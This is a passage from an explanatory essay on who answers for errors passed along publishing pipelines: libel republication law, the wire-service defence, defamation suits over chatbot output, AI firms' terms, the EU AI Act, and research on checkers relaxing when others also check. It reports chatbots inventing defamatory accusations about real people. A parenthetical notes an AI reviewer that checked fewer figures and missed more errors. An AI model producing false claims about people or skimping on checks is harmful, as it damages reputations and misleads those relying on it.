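A *libel* is a published false statement that damages someone's reputation. Under the common law, the judge-made law that England and the United States share, anyone who repeats a libel is liable for it as if they had written it. This *republication rule* applies to every person or company in a pipeline that passes a libel on. Courts in many American states have relaxed the rule for newspapers that reprint news agency stories. AI companies' terms leave the checking to the user, and contracts between publishers and their suppliers mostly settle who pays for errors rather than who checks for them.

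Libel law also covers only some fabrications. Probably nobody could have sued over most of the summer reading list, because a nonexistent book has no reputation to damage. For a clearer example of what the law requires, suppose the contractor's page had falsely said that the historian Piet Maes lost a university post for plagiarism.

### Tyndale Palmer sues the newspapers

In October 1892 hundreds of American newspapers published a false story that a businessman called Tyndale Palmer had cheated his employer, a lighting company. Palmer had gone to Brazil to sell the rights to a new lamp. The story claimed that he sold them for $510,000, told the company the price was $70,000, and split the difference with a hotel owner. *'Bad' News Travels Fast* (File, 2013) traces the story to a Philadelphia newspaper. From there it reached the New York office of the United Press, a news agency, which telegraphed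 it to its subscribers.

Palmer spent much of the next decade suing the papers that had printed it. A trade journal listed 47 suits by Palmer and the hotel owner in 1897. A lawyer for one of the newspapers put the number at about 152, and other estimates were in the hundreds.

The New York Daily News argued that it had trusted the agency. Its publisher testified that he did not generally think it necessary to verify what the United Press sent. To show that the paper already had reason to be wary, Palmer called as a witness a lawyer who had sued it in 1890, apparently over another false United Press story. The jury awarded Palmer $7,500, and the appeal court upheld the award. Judge William Rumsey wrote that "whoever publishes a libel, publishes it at his peril", and that a newspaper could not reduce the damages by pointing to others that had printed the same story. Each publisher was fully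 responsible, as under Naumov and Tao's formal definition.

The rule cost most newspapers little in practice. The plaintiffs won 12 of the 47 listed cases, and several juries awarded about six cents. Courts dismissed 21, mostly because Palmer had not paid the bond needed for a trial. Known settlement amounts ranged from $500 to $1,500, at a time when defending a libel suit cost about $500 on average. One trade journal advised editors to verify telegraphed reports. Another told publishers to fight Palmer in court instead of settling.

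In 1894, however, the Chicago judge Edward Dunne set aside a $15,000 verdict against the Chicago Herald over a different agency story. He thought a newspaper could not deliver the news the public expected "and at the same time verify every item".

### How courts came to excuse reprinting

Florida's Supreme Court adopted a similar view in *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933). The Tampa Morning Tribune had printed two agency stories saying that a congressman's secretary had been indicted for possessing alcohol. The secretary sued and lost. The court held that no newspaper could guarantee every item, or verify everything that established agencies sent, and still publish promptly. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Application for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief*, which 22 media organisations submitted to a California court in 2019, sets out this reasoning.

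The protection has limits. In the passage that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Everything Old Is New Again, Part MDCCCXI* quotes, the court required an "apparently authentic" dispatch from a generally recognised reliable source. A plaintiff could still win by showing that the newspaper had been negligent or reckless in reprinting it. The Digital Media Law Project's *Wire Service Defense* lists four conditions that states with the defence usually apply:

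- The item came from a reputable news agency.
- The publisher did not know that it was false.
- Nothing on the face of the item gave reason to doubt it.
- The publisher did not substantially alter it.

In *Howe v. Detroit Free Press* (Michigan, 1996), the newspaper had reprinted a San Jose Mercury News article that it received through a wire service. In the article, the baseball pitcher Steve Howe said that his father's drinking had caused the family money problems. The father sued and lost. The Michigan Court of Appeals reasoned that newspapers customarily rely on wire services, and that requiring an independent check would demand more than a reasonable person would do in the same position, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Newspaper escapes liability over wire service story* (1996).

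One weakness of this reasoning is that a whole industry can be careless. Chief Justice Hennessey (1985), writing for the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, acknowledged this in *Appleby v. Daily Hampshire Gazette*. Kenneth Appleby had filed about 94 lawsuits over reports that police were digging up his property to look for bodies. Police found none. Four newspapers had printed news agency stories about the search without checking them. Hennessey cited an earlier ruling that negligence throughout a trade does not excuse its members, but still found for the newspapers.

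Appleby reasonably argued that all four newspapers could easily have checked the story because they were close to his home. The court replied that, under such a rule, newspapers would have to predict whether a jury would later think each story was easy to verify. Some local stories are expensive to check, while a phone call may be enough to check a distant one.

Under the opinion, a newspaper may still be negligent if it prints an unchecked story that is inherently improbable or inconsistent, or if it knew or should have known other facts that cast doubt on the story. The ease of checking may then matter. A newspaper in Maes's home town that had just interviewed him in his university office would have trouble defending the plagiarism claim.

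*Appleby* is also more generous than the usual fourth condition. The newspapers' own staff wrote four of the articles, and Hennessey saw no difference between reprinting an agency story and accurately restating it. The Digital Media Law Project, by contrast, warns bloggers that they will probably lose the defence if they rewrite and comment on an item. An editor who asks a chatbot to shorten an agency story therefore risks losing the defence, especially if the shorter version changes "police are investigating" to "police found".

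New York's courts rejected the newspapers' excuse in the 1890s, and the state has never adopted the defence in its Florida form. Instead, it gives republishers a qualified privilege, which they can lose if, for example, they had obvious reasons to doubt the source. The privilege isn't confined to news organisations, so a public relations firm can claim it when it relies on a client's information. In an advocacy brief, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press nevertheless counts New York among at least 16 states that recognise the defence or something close to it, but its list mixes several legal standards.

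The US Supreme Court has also changed the law that all these cases relied on. Since 1964 public officials, and later other public figures, have had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Since 1974 even a private person has had to show some fault on the publisher's part. Rumsey's rule that publishers print at their peril therefore no longer applies to the American press. The wire-service defence is now narrower and mainly concerns whether relying on an agency counts as fault.

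### Do the conditions fit a supplement or a model's draft?

| Usual condition | Agency news story | Syndicated supplement | Language model's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable news agency | Yes | Unsettled, because a features syndicator may not gather news | Probably not, because a model does no reporting |
| Publisher did not know it was false | Usually met | Met if nobody read it | Met if nobody checked it |
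| Nothing on its face raises doubt | Usually met | Depends on the page | Doubtful, because developers warn of errors |
| No substantial alteration | Met if printed as sent | Arguable if the publisher puts its own banner on it | Hard to apply if the user prompts and edits |

Some rulings help a publisher that prints a supplement. Courts have excused newspapers that reprinted a syndicated column and local television stations that broadcast national programmes, though not all under the same standard. But *Layne* concerned dispatches openly from outside agencies, whereas the Chicago Sun-Times put its own name on the Heat Index section. A court might decide that a publisher that presents a page as its own loses the protection given to one that merely passes on someone else's work.

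The first condition is probably the hardest for a model's draft to meet. In *Appleby* the newspapers filed undisputed sworn statements that the Associated Press and United Press International had excellent reputations for accuracy. It would be difficult to show that a chatbot has such a reputation when its developer tells users to check its answers. If a reputable agency used a model to write a story, a newspaper could still argue that it had relied on the agency. That argument is less certain if the agency labelled the story as AI-generated, because a court might treat the label as a reason for doubt. The agency's customers would then have less protection than if it had not disclosed its use of AI.

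Section 230, a federal law from 1996, may give online publishers another defence. It generally protects websites from liability for material that other people supply, and it may cover some reprints, but it does not protect printed pages.

### Does the defence reward not looking?

If an editor at a newspaper reads the page about Maes and wonders whether he really lost his job, the newspaper has a reason for doubt and should make a phone call or cut the sentence. If another newspaper sends the same page straight to the printer, nobody there knows of any reason for doubt, so that newspaper meets the second condition.

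The law does not fully reward the second newspaper, because a court can consider what it should have noticed. But a plaintiff must then show that a careful reader would have seen a problem, which is hard when the text is fluent and the lie is ordinary. The test therefore requires the newspaper to do little more than read for plausibility.

Long before the defence existed, the judge in *Binns v. M'Corkle* (1811), a Pennsylvania case that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, worried that an editor might plant a libel in an obscure paper and then safely reprint it. He proposed asking the jury about the editor's motives. That would expose an editor who planted a libel, but not a newspaper that reprinted one without ever opening the page.

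The main argument for the defence is that it protects small newspapers. If they had to verify every national story, Hennessey argued, many would probably have to print only local news, while richer competitors could afford to check or to fight in court. Plaintiffs can also choose to sue the publisher least able to defend itself. In the California case, a woman sued a small community newspaper, the Palisades News, over an article based on reports by CBS News and the television station KTLA. As far as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press knew, she had sued neither of the larger organisations.

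Newspapers in the 1890s went on printing telegraphed news while Palmer was suing them, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this argument. But most of them paid little or nothing, whereas a small newspaper today might not survive the legal fees, even if it won.

The defence still leaves the injured person someone to sue. Appleby's claims against the agencies were still pending when he lost to the newspapers. This arrangement makes sense when the agency has the reporters and can afford to pay damages. It works badly if the original source is gone, as Palmer found when the United Press closed in 1897.

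On balance, the defence seems right for urgent news from an organisation that does its own reporting. It is much harder to justify for a summer supplement, because *Layne* rests on the need for speed and tips about hammocks aren't urgent. A publisher that has months to ask a supplier whether anyone checks its pages, and doesn't ask, has less excuse than an editor who runs an unchecked agency bulletin at ten at night.

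### Can a warning pass the duty to the user?

When a model generates a defamatory statement, AI companies' main defense is that they told users not to believe everything it produces.

That answer worked in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the group. Riehl was on the group's board, had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had received repeated warnings. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false and did not publish it, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

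In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, which Eric Goldman's blog, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Knowing that a model can make mistakes was not enough, because any developer would then be liable for every error, however careful it had been.
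- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, and could not recover other kinds.

The ruling is weaker evidence about the effect of warnings than it may seem, because Riehl knew the subject and the tool and did not believe the answer. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was so weak that it offers limited guidance, but notes that if warnings alone were enough, there would be little point in bringing such suits. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that the court's assumption about users may become harder to sustain as people trust AI more. She also lists wider republication among the harder problems courts have yet to face.

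That is the usual problem in a pipeline. If Riehl had printed the accusation, Walters could have sued him, and the warnings that protected OpenAI would have counted against Riehl because they gave him a reason to check. His readers would not have seen those warnings. Similarly, when a contractor copies a chatbot's answer into a document without the warning, the syndicator, the publisher and the reader see only the claim.

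Newer rulings have given warnings less weight, although most are preliminary. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false accounts of sexual assault and a criminal record. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in July. Google relied on *Walters* and its own disclaimers. Adams answered that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, while she could not yet tell which warnings had appeared or who had seen them. She also noted that Starbuck says he told Google about the problem before its tools produced these statements. Warnings may be a weaker defence for a company that knew about a particular falsehood and did not correct it.

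The bar for this ruling was very low, since Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a plaintiff could conceivably win. Adams even accepted, for now, the chatbot's claim that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, a figure the chatbot may well have invented.

Google made a similar argument about AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. In January 2026 it told a federal judge in Illinois that disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In September a judge in the same state let part of a defamation suit go ahead. It was brought by James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, who says AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the court treated the presence of a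 disclaimer as a disputed fact. How much a visible disclaimer would help Google therefore remains open.

A court in Munich went further and temporarily barred Google from repeating AI-generated claims that wrongly linked two local publishers to scams, according to the Australian university UTS (2026). Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor, reporting for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, writes that the judges treated the AI-generated overview as a statement in its own right and found that it contained no warning that it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal.

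American AI companies probably can't rely on Section 230 here, because the false words come from their own models rather than from another person. Two law professors make this argument in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). In the Delaware case, Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory.

### What do the AI companies' own terms require?

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts terms about accuracy. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 state, "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case", and call for human review "as appropriate" before the user shares the output. OpenAI's 2022 publication policy offered authors a sample notice stating that the author had reviewed the text and "takes ultimate responsibility for the content of this publication".

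In its terms, Google tells developers who use its Gemini models to "use discretion before relying on, publishing, or otherwise using" what the models produce. This is weaker than OpenAI's wording, because a publisher could use its discretion and decide not to check.

Anthropic has the most specific rule for journalism. Its usage policy lists media and professional journalistic content as a high-risk use, along with law, healthcare and other areas. For these uses, "a qualified professional in that field must review" the content before it goes out, and the customer must disclose the use of AI. When Anthropic revised the policy in 2025, it explained that these requirements apply to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. It's unclear how they apply when a contractor sells a draft to a syndicator, which sells it to a newspaper, which sells it to consumers. Each business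 could say the review belongs at the last step.

Whether Marco Buscaglia used ChatGPT or Claude for the summer reading list, the developer's terms left the checking to him. But those terms are an agreement between the user and the developer, so King Features and the newspapers could not have enforced them. The developer could close an account, but it doesn't normally see what happens to a draft after the user copies it. The terms are more useful to the developer in court, as evidence that it warned the user.

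### When does European law accept human review instead of a label?

The European Union's AI Act deals with disclosure, not accuracy. Under Article 50(4), *deployers* (people and organisations that use an AI system in their work) must disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Breaking it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (for a large firm, whichever is higher).

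A publisher can avoid the label if the text went through "a process of human review or editorial control" before publication and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it, and so answers for it afterwards.

The Act doesn't define human review. Checking each quotation against a recording would surely count, but so might a quick reading for tone, or a copy edit in which the editor looked nothing up. The European Commission's first draft of a voluntary code, from December 2025, asked organisations that use the exception to record the name of the person with editorial responsibility, a description of the review measures and staff, and the date of approval. These records would show that a review took place, but not necessarily which claims anyone had compared with evidence.

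Without the exception, a newspaper might have to label an article after using AI to tidy one paragraph, and readers could learn to ignore the label. But the exception also means that readers get no warning if an editor has reviewed the text, and they have no way of knowing what the review involved.

Article 50(4) is also awkward to apply to a long pipeline. On a natural reading, a contractor who drafts with a chatbot is a deployer, but a publisher that only prints the page may not be, even though it holds editorial responsibility. The contractor may then leave off the label, relying on the newspaper's editors, while the newspaper sees no label and assumes that a person wrote the page. Article 50(4) might not apply to a list of summer novels at all, because such a list may not be a matter of public interest.

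### What do newsroom rules add?

Newsroom policies can be more precise than laws because they apply to known people and work. Three well-known policies require checking at different points.

The Associated Press told its journalists in 2023 to treat anything from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material". This rule is useful because it classifies the text as soon as it arrives, and reporters already know how to handle other unvetted material, such as an anonymous tip or an unverified video. However, it helps an editor later in the process only if someone tells the editor where the material came from.

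The New York Times requires work with generative AI to begin with facts that its journalists have vetted, and requires editors to review the result. The paper still printed the false Pierre Poilievre quotation under this policy. Both the reporter and the editors had a duty to check, so each may have found it easier to rely on the other.

Wired announced in 2023 that it would not publish AI-generated text, except where the use of AI was the point of the story. King Features had a similar ban for its freelancers. Wired still published "Margaux Blanchard", and King Features still distributed Buscaglia's list. A ban is easy to understand and makes it simple to decide who broke the rules, but it can also make editors less suspicious, because they expect no AI text.

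None of the three rules, as stated, specifies how an editor should confirm an unsourced quotation. That depends on the newsroom's ordinary fact-checking procedures.

### A warranty settles who pays

Freelance contracts usually contain a *warranty*, in which the writer typically promises that the work is original, breaks no copyright and libels nobody, and sometimes that its factual statements are true. An *indemnity* normally follows, in which the writer agrees to cover the publisher's losses if a promise turns out to be false. A syndicator may make a similar promise to its customers or refuse to. The Associated Press, for example, has long used its standard copyright notice to disclaim liability for inaccuracies, even though courts let newspapers rely on the accuracy of its stories.

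These clauses put the cost of an error on the person best placed to prevent it, which seems like it should encourage checking, but that person often couldn't pay. As an invented example, if one unchecked page in 500 leads to a $200,000 claim, the expected cost is $400 a page. If checking a page takes $250 worth of time and prevents these claims, somebody should do it.

The contractor has promised to cover the whole loss but owns only $10,000. For the contractor, skipping the $250 check has an expected cost of only $10,000 ÷ 500 = $20. The publisher would bear the other $190,000, an expected cost of $380 a page, so it would save money by checking. But if its managers believe that the indemnity protects them, they will see no reason to check. Insurance can have the same effect, unless the insurer asks how the publisher checks its copy.

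A warranty's wording can also discourage checking. Some warranties promise only that a statement is true "to the best of the writer's knowledge". A writer who never looks up the plagiarism claim can honestly sign even if it is false, but can no longer do so after looking it up and finding the error. Publishers have a good reason to accept such wording, because no freelancer can guarantee every fact, but a sincere signature doesn't give them the evidence they need.

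An indemnity also usually applies only when someone makes a claim. The invented novels on the reading list embarrassed two newspapers but didn't obviously give anyone grounds to sue. A contract that covered only third-party claims would not have compensated either newspaper for losing its readers' trust. The publisher might still sue the freelancer for breaking the warranty, but it would have to prove its loss and then collect the money.

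Contracts can require checking more directly. A syndicator could hold back part of the fee until the contractor has supplied a source for every quotation and book title and an editor has opened a sample of those sources. The contractor would then need the evidence to get paid, even if no one complained.

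## Why do people check less when someone else is checking too?

Someone required to check work by a contract or a newsroom rule may put less effort into checking if a colleague is checking too. Psychologists first studied this effect in emergencies and only later in checking jobs.

### A seizure over the intercom

For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) recruited 72 psychology students at New York University, 59 of them women. Each student sat alone in a small room to discuss college life with others over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter claimed not to be listening. The other voices were recordings. In one, the speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and on their second turn grew louder and less coherent, begged for help and choked. The voice stopped after about two minutes.

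The researchers varied how many other people the student thought could hear this:

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported the seizure before the voice stopped | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who felt solely responsible reported the seizure within the six minutes allowed. In the largest group, 38% never did.

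Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. They also said that the other listeners hadn't affected what they did, but the response rates contradict this. People may rely on others without noticing. Marco Buscaglia never said he was counting on King Features to check the summer reading list, but that is only weak evidence that he wasn't.

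Darley and Latané suggest three reasons for the delay: the group shares the duty to act, it shares the blame for not acting, and people who can't see what the others are doing can tell themselves that somebody has already gone for help. A publisher that receives pages with no note of what anyone checked is in much the same position, since it can assume that somebody has already checked them.

If each of five listeners has a 31% chance of reporting the seizure, and they act independently, there is about an 84% chance that at least one reports it, almost the same as for a lone listener. But help would have come later from the group, because after 45 seconds about half of the lone listeners had acted and nobody in the largest group had.

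Checking work differs from responding to an emergency. The students knew that something was wrong and had to decide whether to act, while worrying about looking foolish or spoiling the experiment. An editor checking a page of book recommendations doesn't know whether it contains an error, and risks no embarrassment by looking the books up in a library catalogue. The students could only leave the room or stay, but an editor can also check halfheartedly, and afterwards nobody, including the editor, may be able to tell. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people check for errors and the researchers know how many there are.

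### The robot that missed five defects

In their 2023 experiment, Cymek and colleagues asked students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The analysis included 42 students, some of whom worked alone. The others received each image after a robot arm had supposedly inspected it and marked the defects in red, though the researchers had placed the marks themselves. The first 240 images contained 72 defects, and the robot appeared to find them all. In the last 80 images, it marked 19 defects and missed five.

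People working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.30. The second group therefore missed more than twice as many defects, 1.70 compared with 0.77.

Each image stayed blurred except for a small window the participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. The two groups hardly differed on these measures. Both uncovered roughly 90% of each board, and both started at about 19 seconds an image and sped up to about 11. Participants in both groups also said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task.

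Cymek and colleagues think that people working after the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this to a study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the autopilot's mode display but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

Visible effort is poor evidence of attention. An editor can log time on a text and scroll through every page, yet still miss an invented quotation.

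The evidence for a difference between the groups is not very strong, however. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference also has another possible explanation. By the last 80 images, people working alone had found dozens of defects, while those working after the robot had not met any unmarked ones. People searching X-rays and baggage scans tend to miss targets that rarely appear, even when they are the only ones searching. Someone who took full responsibility could therefore still have missed more defects after 240 images in which the robot had left nothing to find. An editor who handles copy from a reliable contractor could miss errors for the same reason.

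### Does it help to hide the first checker's findings?

In a *blind second check*, the second checker doesn't see the first one's conclusion. Cymek compared blind and visible checks in two experiments published in 2024, with 60 and 57 participants. The participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. The 320 images contained only 36 Es, and a frame around the images changed colour if the search took too long.

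Some participants worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two, though nobody had a real partner. Cymek calculated team results afterwards by combining a first inspector's finds with a second inspector's.

In the blind experiment, second inspectors saw no marks. In the other experiment, they saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first 240 images and missing from the last 80, which contained nine targets.

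| Average result | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: targets found per 80 images, out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Visible marks: targets found in the last 80 images, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Visible marks: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Visible marks: false alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

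In the blind experiment, team members searched about as long and as thoroughly as people working alone, so there was no sign of social loafing. When marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors. But they were not significantly faster than people working alone, which is the comparison that defines loafing. Part of the gap between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors were somewhat slower than people working alone. They may have taken longer because they knew a colleague would see their marks, or the difference may be due to chance.

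Teams clearly did better than individuals in both experiments. In the blind one, they found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. They also raised more false alarms. Publishers have less reason to worry about false alarms than radiologists do, because a false alarm in a newsroom usually means an unnecessary phone call, while one in radiology can mean a frightening week and more tests for the patient.

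The two kinds of team found almost the same number of targets, but that doesn't settle whether hiding the findings matters, because the score for visible marks combines real first inspectors with second inspectors who never saw those inspectors' marks. By then, the second inspectors were looking at images with no marks. A Dutch study of real mammograms that Cymek cites found that blind reading detected marginally more cancers, with slightly more false alarms.

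Showing people earlier work can also help. The University of Marburg's *New publication on sequential collaboration* (2024) describes research in which people worked on one another's judgments in turn and could decline to contribute. Both the sequence and the freedom to decline made the judgments more accurate. This approach suits tasks in which people know different things and can tell when they have nothing to add. But when a fact-checker declines to comment on a quotation, the next person can't tell whether the checker found it fine or never looked at it.

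Earlier experiments found a larger effect when people could see their partner's findings. Cymek and Manzey had participants check the quality of chemical products while doing two other tasks. When second checkers couldn't see the first checker's ratings, neither loafed. When second checkers could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less and missed more defects than people working alone. They didn't put the effort they saved into the task that was theirs alone. Even so, the teams found more defects than individuals did.

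*Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) is the study closest to editing. Participants looked for errors in a document. The second reader spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not when the first reader was less reliable. A language model's draft may look like the reliable reader's work because it has few spelling mistakes to signal other errors.

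### When only the team gets a score

In other experiments, two people monitor the same system at the same time. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey asked 36 people to run a simulated chemical plant. An automated system reported the state of a reaction 144 times, and participants could verify each report by opening two readings. They also had two other jobs to do.

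People who believed they were the only monitor fully checked about 112 of the 144 reports. Those who believed the person at the next workstation was monitoring too checked about 85. The researchers had told this second group that only the team's performance would count, and that an error either partner found would count for both. Two partners together covered 125 reports, not significantly more than one person working alone.

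The automated system never failed in that experiment, but it did in Cymek's later *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and again the teams did no better than individuals. But paired participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than individuals did.

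### Trust, anonymity and redundancy

An editor might have any of three reasons for not calling the historian Piet Maes to check a quotation in which he supposedly recommends *The Herring Clerks*. The contractor may have been reliable before, so the editor expects the quotation to be genuine. Nobody may be able to tell later which editor missed the error. Or the editor may think the call is redundant because a colleague will make it.

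A model in Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, helps to show how these beliefs affect a check. Let q be the probability, in the checker's view, that a draft contains an error. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to fix it, and c the cost, also in minutes, if it gets out. If the chance of still missing the error falls exponentially as the search goes on, the best time to spend is

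V = κ · ln(q(c − R)/κ)

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600. A checker who expects errors in 10% of drafts should spend about 12 minutes on each. A checker who trusts the writer more, and expects errors in only 1%, should spend less than one minute. If that trust is misplaced and the true rate is still 10%, about 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. (When Lijo misled an AI reviewer in this way, it checked fewer figures and missed more, but this is no direct evidence about people.)

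Believing that someone else will catch errors can have exactly the same effect. Suppose the checker thinks a colleague will catch nine errors in ten and fix each one in the same 10 minutes. The expected loss from missing an error, c − R, then falls to a tenth of what it was, and the best checking time is again less than a minute. Anonymity has a similar effect on a checker who counts only the losses they will bear themselves.

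Checking less is reasonable if these beliefs are true. An editor with an excellent colleague can reasonably spend the time on something else. But if the colleague reasons the same way, each may rely on the other for checks that neither does.

The 2018 experiment is the best evidence that anonymity leads to loafing, because the loafing disappeared when participants expected individual feedback. But anonymity isn't always enough to cause loafing. In Cymek's blind experiment, participants also knew that only the team's result would count, and they worked as hard as people on their own.

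The document study supports the role of trust, and so does research Cymek reviews on inspectors of copper parts. One group of second inspectors heard that their partner was highly experienced, while another heard only that they had a partner. Both groups could see that the first inspector found just 66% of the flaws. The two groups performed equally well, so a partner's visible mistakes seem to have mattered more than the partner's reputation. People sometimes work harder to make up for a weak partner. Anonymity can't explain that, since a weak partner doesn't make anyone easier to identify.

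A newspaper that never checks its syndicator's pages does not see the mistakes that would correct its trust.

The evidence that people relax because somebody will check after them is weaker. First inspectors of the copper parts knew that a second inspection would follow, yet they found as many flaws as people working alone. First inspectors didn't relax in Cymek's experiments either. These laboratory results give little support to the complaint at Der Spiegel that the checking department made writers lazy, although the inspectors only had to inspect, while writers also have a story to finish.

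If the same holds in publishing, a syndicator that knows a contractor is careful may be more likely to relax than a contractor who knows that the syndicator has editors. But the monitoring experiments show that people can also relax when a partner works alongside them. The results may differ because participants in those experiments had other tasks competing for their attention and were checking a system that rarely or never failed.

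### What happens on hospital wards

Most of these experiments involved a few dozen people from university participant pools, who did an unfamiliar task among strangers. They knew that researchers were recording their work, which may have kept their effort up. Most of the tasks were also visual, such as finding a crack in a picture of a circuit board. This is closer to proofreading than to verification, because the error is visible in the picture. Verification requires an editor to check something outside the text, which may be more tempting to skip than a glance at a picture.

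Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of whether nurses do this and what affects it. Earlier observational research had found that nurses carried out the required check for between about half and almost all of doses.

Even high rates of double-checking may not show that the second check was independent. At an Australian children's hospital, researchers observed 3,563 doses for which the rules required a double check. Nurses made an independent second check for 1.0% of them. For 92.5% the check was "primed", meaning the second nurse had been given some of the answer before checking. The other 6.5% received an incomplete check or none. A form with two signatures could look the same whether the check was independent or primed.

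Confirming a colleague's answer is much easier than working it out again. At a British children's hospital, nurses carried out 11 of the 15 steps in a double check more than 90% of the time, but they independently recalculated the dose in only 30% of cases.

Nurses attributed missed checks to interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse, and some deliberately skipped the check for medicines they considered low-risk. Loafing is therefore probably not the main reason. But in one study, nurses said they were more likely to double-check when they trusted their colleagues less. Junior nurses were also reluctant to challenge senior ones, much as Rolling Stone's fact-checker gave way to the editors above her.

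Researchers still don't know whether double checks prevent medication errors. A 2020 review that Zhao and colleagues cite identified three good-quality studies. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks. These results can't show that independent checks are useless, because hospitals have seldom established how many of their checks were independent.

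One observational study does support double checks. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, examined 452 prescriptions at a hospital in Rio de Janeiro. Nurses had omitted doses from 11 of the 260 prescriptions with a recorded double check (4.2%) and from 27 of the 192 without one (14.1%). The paper describes this as a 30% reduction, but the first rate is 30% of the second, so omissions were about 70% less common. The check may not have caused the whole difference, because nurses on a busy shift might both forget a dose and have no time for a second check.

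### People reviewing AI drafts

There is still little direct research on how people check AI-written text. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) finds that not much is known about why and how everyday users do it.

In an experiment, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. epocrates, another medical site, dates the paper to April 2025 and reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to fix each error properly.

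Each doctor in this simulation was the last person to see the reply, so the doctors probably weren't relying on a later checker. Trust in the draft is a better explanation, since 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. But the study apparently had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught more errors in a colleague's draft.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) compares human and AI writing. Authors edited abstracts of scientific papers, in some cases without knowing who or what had written them. They changed the AI-written abstracts less, by about 63 characters on average, and thought they were closer to ready for submission. Perhaps those abstracts needed fewer changes. The experiment measured edits, not missed errors, so it doesn't show that the authors were careless. But if editors take good prose as a sign that a text is nearly finished,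 they may stop before checking the facts.

Telling reviewers that AI wrote something may make them more suspicious. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, respondents reported relying less on trust in the author and on the author's explanation when reviewing AI-written code, though they did not report using more kinds of checks. Some added safeguards, such as rejecting a change until a person could explain it. However, the survey relies on reviewers' accounts of their own habits, and the seizure experiment showed how unreliable such accounts can be.

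Human checking of machine-made text can work well. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition tools in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking a transcript may be able to remember or replay the original speech, whereas an AI-generated reading list has no such original. The same review warns that omissions can be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

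None of these studies of AI text tested whether reviewers check less when they believe somebody else is checking too. Researchers could test this by planting errors in drafts and telling only half of the participants that another editor would read the text. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in the plans an AI tool made before writing.

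## How much safety does another check add?

A second check can remove only the errors that the first one left, so it helps a great deal if the two checkers tend to miss different errors and hardly at all if they miss the same ones. The rates and costs in the calculations below are made up for illustration, unless they come from a named study.

### Four checks that should leave almost nothing

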